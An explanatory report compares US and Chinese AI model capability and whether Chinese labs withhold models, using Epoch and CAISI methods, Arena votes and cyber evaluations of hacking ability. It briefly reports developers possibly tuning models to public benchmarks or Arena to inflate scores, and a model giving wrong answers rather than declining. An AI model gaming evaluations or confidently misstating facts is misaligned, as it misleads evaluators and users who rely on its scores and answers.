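# Are Chinese AI labs behind the US frontier, or withholding their best models?

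## What are the two explanations, and how could both be partly true?

The strongest publicly available AI models come from US companies, and Chinese companies usually release comparable models some months later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures this gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into a single scale of model capability. Every model at the top of that scale since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average over the same period, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

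Estimates of the American lead have changed a lot. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) writes that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some experts put the lead at three years or more. By July 2026, according to Chow, new models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba had seemingly cut the lead to weeks. (Alibaba owns the newspaper that published the article.) In June 2026, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had spoken of six to nine months.

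Such estimates rest mainly on models that outsiders can test, and two explanations fit them. The lag explanation is that Chinese labs reach each level of capability later than American labs do, and their releases show roughly what they can build. The withholding explanation is that stronger Chinese models already exist, but the state or the companies keep them from the public. In a June 2026 Axios article, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, the former Facebook security leader Alex Stamos said it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good", but he named no such model. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, supported the lag explanation in the same article, saying that China lacks the best chips and the vast amounts of data that a competitive frontier model needs.

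Both explanations can be partly right. A Chinese lab may reach a given level of capability later than an American lab and then also wait longer to release the model. American labs hold unreleased models too, which narrows the gap between public releases. We therefore need to estimate how many months of that gap come from each cause.

### Basic terms

The frontier is the highest level of capability any AI model has reached by a given date, including models nobody outside the developer has seen. The released frontier counts only models outsiders can use. Many writers use "frontier" for both. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, defines frontier models as the most capable ones "available at a given time". This definition suits a study of how open models spread, but it leaves out any model a lab has kept to itself.

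An internal model is one that only people inside the company that built it can use. Developers give outsiders access to a model in two main ways. With an application programming interface (API), customers send requests over the internet while the model stays on the provider's servers. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's learned parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it, and the developer cannot take the files back. Luong finds that most Chinese labs publish their weights, while the leading US labs keep theirs closed.

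A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for scoring models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, used to train a model. In Luong's comparison of the two countries' top models for 2025, Grok 4, from the US company xAI, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 33 times as much as the 1.5 × 10²⁵ used for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

### The Chinese labs and their releases

Six Chinese companies come up often in comparisons with the United States. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) traces DeepSeek to a side project at a quantitative hedge fund and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, to Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. MiniMax is a smaller company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The other two are the technology giants Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which makes the Doubao and Seed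 models. Gul counts dozens more companies behind them, including the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips.

Their leading releases since the start of 2025 include these:

- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1. Luong treats it as the signal that Chinese labs could approach the frontier despite US controls on chip exports.
- December 2025: DeepSeek released V3.2-Speciale, by Luong's account the first open model capable of gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad questions.
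- June 2026: Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which Axios compared with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out with tools.
- 23 June 2026: ByteDance released Doubao Seed 2.1, as 杨 (2026), in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*, reported.
- July 2026: Moonshot released Kimi K3, the occasion for Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).
- 3 August 2026: Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max, its largest model up to then, according to Gulf Times' *Alibaba unveils its largest AI model yet* (2026).
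- 16 November 2026: Alibaba released Qwen4-Max. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was already out by that date, since Alibaba compared its own scores with it, as Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) records.
- 3 December 2026: MiniMax released M4, in the evening according to 刘 (2026), in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*.

DeepSeek and Z.ai had also released newer versions of their models by the time M4 appeared. Paul (2026), in *MiniMax unveils M4, claiming multimodal frontier-level AI built for constrained hardware*, names DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3 among M4's rivals and reports that MiniMax concedes M4 still trails the leading closed models from abroad.

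In its M4 announcement, MiniMax calls the model "the most intelligent model we have ever trained". "Trained" includes internal models, whereas "released" would not, so MiniMax is in effect denying that it is holding back a better model. The claim is advertising, and a company ordered to hide a stronger model would be unlikely to disclose it. Still, the plain reading is that MiniMax released its best model and knows that it trails the US frontier.

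### Five meanings of "holding back"

From here on, "withholding" means keeping back a finished model, its weights or some of its abilities, whether by state order or by the developer's choice. The everyday phrase "holding back" is looser and can refer to five different things, which affect the release record in different ways.

A government can ban a release. The model then stays internal, outside testers can't score it, and the full delay adds to the apparent Chinese lag. This isn't unique to China. In June 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration was debating how best to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of safety and national security concerns.

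A state can also limit foreign access to a model, for example through export rules, while people inside China still use it. The developer has technically released the model, but testing organisations abroad may be unable to run it. If so, they will conclude that China reached that level of capability later than it did.

A company may itself choose to withhold a model, out of caution or for profit, and often it withholds only the weights. Alibaba sells access to Qwen4-Max but has kept the weights closed, which it did not do with earlier Qwen flagships, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Under a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, a model needs separate approvals for online service and open weights, so it can be approved for one and not the other, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone with API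 access can still test what a model can do when only its weights are withheld. But a comparison that counts only open models would leave out Qwen4-Max and make China look further behind.

A lab can also release a model with some abilities removed. According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026), a software directory entry, MiniMax reduced the cybersecurity abilities of the public version of M4 and will give a separate Cyber edition only to approved security research institutions. A directory entry is weak evidence. If it is accurate, M4's scores on general benchmarks would be about right, but its scores on tests of hacking skill would understate what MiniMax has in house.

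The last kind of delay is ordinary testing before a launch, which takes days or weeks. Alibaba opened Qwen4-Max to a limited group on 11 November and to everyone on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reports that MiniMax offered M4 through its API at once but is holding the weights until its own staff and outside evaluators have checked the model's safety, which the company hopes will take only weeks. Labs in both countries test before they launch, so these delays largely cancel out in a comparison.

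### Splitting the gap into lag and delay

Three quantities turn the question into arithmetic. Take any fixed level of capability. The release gap is the time between the first US release at that level and the first Chinese release at that level. The capability lag is the time between the first US lab and the first Chinese lab reaching it internally, whether or not they release anything. A release delay is the time a developer holds a model between having it internally and letting outsiders use it. Each release date is an internal date plus a delay. Subtracting the American release date from the Chinese one gives:

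release gap = capability lag + (Chinese release delay − US release delay)

Outsiders can observe the release gap. They mostly have to estimate the other three terms, and the same gap fits very different values of them. Suppose the release gap is eight months, close to the average that Epoch AI found:

| Chinese release delay (months) | US release delay (months) | Difference (months) | Capability lag (months) |
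|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | −4 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

If US and Chinese labs delay release equally, the release gap equals the capability lag, however long the delays are. In the second row, a US lab reaches the level in month 0 and releases in month 2, while a Chinese lab reaches it in month 2 and releases in month 10. The public sees a gap of eight months, of which two are lag and six come from the longer Chinese delay. In the third row, the US delay is the longer one. If US labs hold their models for five months and Chinese labs for one, the eight-month release gap understates the true lag, which is a year.

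Parity, in the last row, requires Chinese labs to hold back their models eight months longer than US labs hold back theirs. If US labs wait two months before release, Chinese labs have to wait ten. An eight-month delay in China would be enough only if US labs released every model the day they had it. Finding a strong internal model at a Chinese lab would therefore not by itself establish parity, because any lab that tests before launch has, for a while, something better than its public model.

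The formula uses each country's release delay, which can be shorter than that of its most secretive lab. If DeepSeek reached some level in January and never released the model, but Moonshot released one of the same level in April, the Chinese release delay for that level would be three months. With as many competing developers as Gul describes, a single company that withholds its best model can hide China's position only until its rivals catch up. A long delay for the whole country would require a state order that binds every lab, or one lab so far ahead that no other Chinese lab could match it.

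Public statements can put an upper limit on one Chinese lab's delay. IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026) reports that Alibaba announced on 22 September 2026 that Qwen4 was in training. Qwen4-Max went on general release 55 days later. If Alibaba had no finished version in September, it held the model for less than two months. With a Chinese delay of that length and a release gap of eight months, the formula gives a capability lag of at least six months, even if US labs hold nothing back. This estimate covers only one model from one company, and it relies on the company's own statement about when training was under way.

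The release gap is also hard to measure, because it requires deciding when two models are at the same level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 calculates that Kimi K3 came out seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5 and 49 days after Opus 4.8. If K3 is equal to GPT-5.6-Sol, the gap is a week. The gap is longer if K3 only equals an older American model, and scaling01 doubts that the launch benchmarks settle which model it equals.

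### Why the answer matters

At the present pace, a few months' difference in the lag matters a great deal. scaling01 estimates that the length of software engineering tasks models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a leader two months ahead can complete tasks about 1.4 times as long, and a leader 12 months ahead can complete tasks eight times as long. The size of the lag also helps show whether US export controls work, which Luong describes as aimed mainly at the advanced chips used for frontier training. If Chinese labs were two months behind but their public releases were eight months behind, the controls would have slowed them far less than the releases suggest. Military and cyber defenders who judged Chinese capability by public models could then be caught by surprise, because they would be preparing for what Chinese labs could do half a year ago or more. The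 lag also matters for proposals to slow AI development jointly. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested considering a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and that Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. If every US lab waited two months and no Chinese lab did, a two-month lead would disappear, while a 12-month lead would shrink to ten. A joint agreement would spare the United States from slowing down alone, but each government would then want to know what the other side's labs already have running internally, which can't be learned from public releases.

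## How is a lag in months calculated, and what do the calculations show?

To calculate a lag, evaluators combine many benchmarks into one score per model, plot the scores against release dates and measure the gap along the time axis. They use many benchmarks because a single one can't establish that a US model and a Chinese one are equally capable. In US government tests, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest but solved less than half as many hacking challenges. The main published figures come from Epoch AI and from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek's new model eight months behind the frontier, while Epoch put the best open models four months behind. Much of that difference arises because the two organisations define a lag differently.

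### From test results to a date

CAISI (2026) describes its method in an appendix to its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The method starts with a grid that has a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark task. Each cell records whether the model solved the task. The chart in the evaluation used data from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

CAISI then applies item response theory, a technique from educational testing. AI models take the place of students, and tasks take the place of exam questions. CAISI uses the simplest version, which describes each task by a single number:

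p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two more raise it to 88%. A fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the whole grid, so a task that only strong models solve gets a high δ.

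In this formula, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI can therefore publish abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving any given task, and a 200-point lead means about three times.

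CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) because some have more benchmarks than others. Within each domain, it weights the benchmarks equally.

The last step is to convert scores into months. CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and fits a straight line through the US models that were the country's best when they came out. A Chinese model's lag is the number of months between its release and the earlier date at which the US line reaches the same score.

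### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. Each figure below is the share of tasks solved:

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
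| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall score | | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

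GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a day before V4 Pro, leads it by 460 points, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 199 points, which gives it about three times the odds and means it would succeed about 76% of the time on the same task. The percentages in the table are closer than these because every benchmark also includes tasks that both models solve easily and tasks that neither can solve.

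V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months. CAISI also found that the US frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly that much. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them. Across all seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

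Random error has little effect on the eight-month lag. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the US leaders gained about 460 points in eight and a half months, or about 54 a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's margin of error of 28 points either way changes the lag by only about two weeks.

The choice of benchmarks matters far more. V4 Pro comes within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine, but trails by 33 to 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only test in their domain, so each carries a fifth of the weight across these nine tests, while PortBench carries a tenth. The three tests where V4 Pro did worst against GPT-5.5 therefore carry half the weight. CAISI could reasonably defend this choice on the grounds that several of the other tests are nearly exhausted. When every model scores above 90%, a benchmark has little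 room left to show a lead.

### DeepSeek's own results and the dispute over held-out tests

According to CAISI, the benchmark results in DeepSeek's technical report indicate that V4 Pro is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. That implies a lag of about two months, compared with eight months on another set of benchmarks.

A developer can choose benchmarks that flatter its model and can also train the model towards well-known tests. CAISI used two held-out benchmarks, which guard against such training because their questions aren't public. ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set contains abstract reasoning puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. PortBench, which CAISI built, requires a model to rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language. In software engineering, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by five points on the public SWE-Bench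 Verified and by 16 on the private PortBench. One would expect a wider gap on the private test if DeepSeek had tuned V4 Pro to public ones, but PortBench may also demand skills that V4 Pro lacks for other reasons. V4 Pro also did badly on a benchmark that wasn't held out, CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose hacking challenges CAISI drew from an existing training platform.

Critics objected to CAISI's selection of benchmarks. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular Hacker News thread where commenters called the evaluation a "hit piece" and attacked its held-out benchmarks. They have a point about transparency, since outsiders can't rerun PortBench. CAISI, an agency of a government competing with China, also developed two of the three tests that decide the result, and it estimated V4 Pro's score on the cyber test from only part of it.

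However, CAISI took some precautions. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a faulty set-up.

Other testers place V4 Pro at a similar level. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 70 narrow cyber tests and placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, V4 Pro scores 149.2 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch's index relies heavily on public benchmarks, so CAISI's similar result is unlikely to be a product of its private tests. The eight-month figure for V4 Pro looks sound. It may be slightly too long for China as a whole, because Epoch rates two earlier Chinese releases, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, between one and two points higher than V4 Pro.

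### How Epoch builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also puts models and tests on one scale, but it doesn't require every model to have taken the same tests. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that if enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a statistical model can estimate how hard each test is and link the tests together. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, whose models are among those ranked, funded the research paper behind the method, but the index belongs to Epoch.

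The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is close to CAISI's:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the difficulty of a whole benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope, which CAISI's version lacks. The slope describes how sharply a benchmark separates models near its own level of difficulty. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% requires a gain of about 35 ECI points for WeirdML and only about 13 for ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore distinguishes better between models near that level, but less well between models far above or below it.

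Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores. It doesn't use release dates, companies or training compute, so the fit doesn't assume that newer models are better. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch publishes the average of that range with a 90% interval.

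Raw capabilities have no natural unit, so Epoch AI scales the ECI to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch calls the scale arbitrary, and it has no maximum, so a gap in percent means very little. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Moonshot's Kimi K3 (157.3) is also about 3% below Anthropic's Fable 5 (162.5) on the ECI, but those five points represent more than four months of progress at the US rate of recent years. The percentage would also be different if Epoch had chosen other anchors for the scale.

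ECI scores can also change after publication, when the method is revised or new benchmarks are added. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes one such revision. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 144.6 in one Epoch dataset and 146.5 in a later one, although the model had not changed. At the current pace of progress, that difference equals about a month and a half, so comparisons should only use scores from the same dataset.

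### Seven months, four months and eight points

For every day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available that day and finds the last date when the leading US model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The resulting US–China gap averages seven months. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. When Epoch did this calculation, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the average doesn't cover the main releases of 2026.

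In a newer comparison, Epoch AI found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average, and by eight ECI points. This roughly indicates the gap between China and the US, since nearly all leading Chinese models had open weights and the leading US ones didn't.

Those two numbers seem inconsistent. In Epoch's September data, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a rise of eight points takes about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

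Most of the difference comes from a lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch bootstraps its index, refitting it many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. If the open model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these refits, Epoch counts the two as level. An open model can therefore score a couple of points lower and still count as level, so it is recorded as catching up sooner and the lag is shorter. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

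The remaining month arises because recent progress was faster than the long-run trend. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top score rose at about 16.5 points a year. At that rate, an eight-point gain takes just under six months.

The four-month figure is therefore best read as a lower bound. It measures how long ago the US leader was last too close to the best open model for Epoch's data to tell them apart. Epoch gives two further reasons the figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for public ones, and closed labs don't always release their most capable models.

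### Looking backward and looking forward

All the lags so far are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the US frontier was at the level of today's best Chinese model. On the day a Chinese model comes out, this lag equals the release gap at its level of capability. A forward-looking gap measures how long China will need to reach the level of today's best US model. scaling01 points out that this is a forecast, and so less certain.

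The backward and forward gaps can differ a lot. If both countries improve at constant rates, the backward gap is the difference in points divided by the US rate, and the forward gap is the same difference divided by the Chinese rate. Suppose the United States leads by seven points and gains 14 a year, while China gains ten. The backward gap is six months, and the forward gap, the time China needs to reach the present US level, is more than eight months.

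In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that proposals to slow AI development should consider how the gap would change if US labs slowed down, which even a good forecast may not address. Chinese progress might slow too, because part of China's capability comes from US models and chips.

Both kinds of gap can change a lot with a small difference in score, because models come out only every few weeks or months. Kimi K3 scored 157.33 in Epoch's September data, so Epoch's one-point rule would treat any US model scoring up to 158.33 as its equal. GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March 2026, scored 158.55, just above that limit, so the lag runs from 5 March to K3's release on 16 July, a little over four months. If GPT-5.4 Pro had scored a quarter of a point lower, the count would have started with the next US record in late April, and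 the lag would have been less than three months.

scaling01 deals with this problem by giving a bracket. K3 falls between GPT-5.3 Codex, which was 5.3 months old when K3 came out, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which was 4.4 months old. The alternative is to measure against a trend line, as CAISI does. A trend line removes the jumps, but it can hide a real change of pace.

The lag also grows until a better Chinese model comes out. DeepSeek V3.2 was nearly seven months behind the US trend when it was released in December 2025. Eight weeks later it was still China's best model on the index, and was almost nine months behind. An average over every day, such as Epoch's, includes these waits, so it shows a longer lag than a figure taken on the day of a Chinese release.

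### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

The table uses Epoch's September 2026 data to show the lag over time with a single set of scores. It lists eight Chinese models that set a national record on the index. For each model, it gives the date when Epoch's US trend line reached the same score and the time from that date to the model's release.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | US trend reached this score | Lag at release (months) |
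|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.7 | mid-Nov 2024 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 Jul 2025 | 144.8 | late Mar 2025 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | 146.5 | early May 2025 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 148.2 | mid-Jun 2025 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 Mar 2026 | 149.4 | mid-Jul 2025 | 8.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 151.0 | late Aug 2025 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | early Nov 2025 | 6.4 |
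| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 157.3 | mid-Feb 2026 | 5.1 |

The lag grew through 2025 and the first months of 2026, peaked at about eight months, and then shrank to about five. These figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch's published range of four to 14 months, which comes from older scores and a different rule. They are also imprecise, since K3's 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7 corresponds to a lag of three to seven months.

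Other evidence partly supports this. In *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, tomwong001 reads CAISI's May chart as two lines with similar slopes, six to nine months apart, so at that point CAISI's data did not show China catching up. But the UK's AISI found a narrower gap in cyber. Clark reports that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, one of those open models, was 4.3 months behind.

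The US lead fell from nearly 11 ECI points in late April to about five after K3, partly because the top US score stopped rising. Fable 5, released on 9 June, still had the highest ECI on 1 September, as neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 beat it. If US companies held back stronger models over the summer, some of the narrowing reflects release delays rather than faster Chinese progress.

Epoch's September data contain no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, so it is harder to establish whether a Chinese model has matched it yet. scaling01 converted Anthropic's own version of the index and estimated an ECI of 161 for Mythos Preview, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. No Chinese model in the September data reaches 161. K3 comes closest, and its interval only just overlaps with the estimate for Mythos Preview. In July, scaling01 projected that the Chinese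 trend would reach 161 around 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. Moonshot's own trend is steeper and would reach 161 around 23 December 2026. But scaling01 based these projections on its own preliminary score of 155.5 for K3. Epoch's September score is almost two points higher, which makes an earlier date more plausible.

CAISI's figure of about eight months is from May and predates K3. The later *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. It found K3 significantly below the best US models but didn't convert the difference into months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

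A reasonable estimate of the current release gap is five to eight months, most likely six. K3's five-month lag on the ECI is probably a little low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests. CAISI's eight months is probably too high by now, because the lag on the ECI fell by about two and a half months between Kimi K2.6 in April and K3 in July. An equal fall on CAISI's scale would leave a lag of five and a half months.

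The autumn releases could raise or lower this estimate. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November. If Epoch's trend line is extended to the end of the year, a score of about 162 on the ECI would mean the gap at the model's release was still five months. A score nearer 159 would mean the gap was back to eight months.

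## Why do some tests show near parity and others a wide gap?

The same difference in ability can look small on one test and large on another. People who compare two short answers often can't tell which model is stronger, while on a long task with many steps, a small weakness leads to a large gap in scores. When the gap is measured in months, most results from 2026 are fairly close together, with Chinese models about four to seven months behind. The remaining unevenness could come from tuning to public benchmarks, distillation from models that refuse dangerous requests, or deliberate removal of abilities before release. Only deliberate removal would mean that a Chinese lab has a better model than it has released.

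### Results that suggest parity

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the performance gap between US and Chinese models "has effectively closed". In March 2026 the top American model on the Arena leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, which was 39 points (2.7%) above the 1,464 scored by the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

Arena ranks models by user preference. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns these votes into scores on the same chess-style scale that CAISI uses. A 39-point lead means voters would prefer Opus 4.6 about 56% of the time.

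The 2.7% gap is as uninformative as a percentage gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the expected votes would stay the same but the gap would fall to 1.6%. Converting the points into time is more useful. The best American score rose by 98 points in the 13 months after February 2025, when OpenAI's o1 led the American models with 1,405. At that rate of 7.5 points a month, 39 points is about five months of progress.

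On CAISI's scale, by contrast, the US leaders gained about 54 points a month. CAISI counts the tasks a model solves, and many of them are hard. Arena's voters compare two models, often on requests that both can handle, and they can't easily check a difficult proof. Two models that differ a lot on hard work can therefore split the votes almost evenly.

Developers may also be able to raise an Arena score without making the model better in general. In a 2025 analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues found that training on more Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from Arena. They also warned that developers can distort the ranking by trying out several variants in private. The concern also applies to US labs. Critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of Llama 4 to climb leaderboards, which Meta disputed.

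Kimi K3's results were the strongest evidence for parity. When Moonshot released the model in July 2026, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding test, Axios reported. Front-end code creates the part of a website that users see, so voters can judge it by looking at the page. K3 also placed above Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking, at 40% lower cost.

Moonshot itself conceded, in a passage that Clark quotes, that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 handles real work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, soon found one weakness in tests of factual knowledge. K3 answered 46% of the questions correctly, up from 33% for the older K2.6. But when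 it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 51% of the time instead of declining to answer, up from 39%. Voters who don't know the facts themselves would probably miss these errors.

### The cyber evaluation of Kimi K3

A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation of K3's hacking ability and found a wide gap. Their first test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, in which models try to build attacks on 41 known flaws in browser software. A model earns partial credit for each milestone toward a working attack. K3 scored 32%, while the leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

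The gap was even wider at the top milestone, full control of the target. K3 reached it on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models averaged 20. Bad luck is unlikely to explain K3's result, because a model with a 7% chance on each task would fail all 41 only one time in 20.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best US models. The simulated network had no active defenders, so even a full success does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

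Long tasks exaggerate differences between models because errors compound. Suppose one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 85% of the time. They would look nearly equal on a test of single steps, but on a task that requires ten correct steps, the first would finish about 60% of its attempts and the second about 20%.

The gap also depends on which US models are used for comparison. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the evaluation did not name the top US models, but American cyber ability had just risen sharply. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen since it began testing in 2023. Such a jump immediately widens the gap in scores, but it does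 not change how long ago the US frontier was at K3's level.

K3's overall cyber score in this evaluation is based on ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model allowed only some of the usual tests. UK AISI and CAISI also switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. That is the right choice for measuring a capability lag, but the 76% doesn't show what the public could get from those models.

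### GLM-5.2 and the gap between open and closed models

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers more domains than the K3 evaluation, and it shows how the size of the gap depends on the test. Each figure below is a percentage score, and the last column is Mythos Preview's lead over GLM-5.2 in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Lead |
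|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | yes | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 | −2.8 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 0.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience (science) | yes | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 8.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | yes | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 | 26.3 |
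| ExploitBench (cyber) | yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| PortBench (software) | no | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 | 38.4 |

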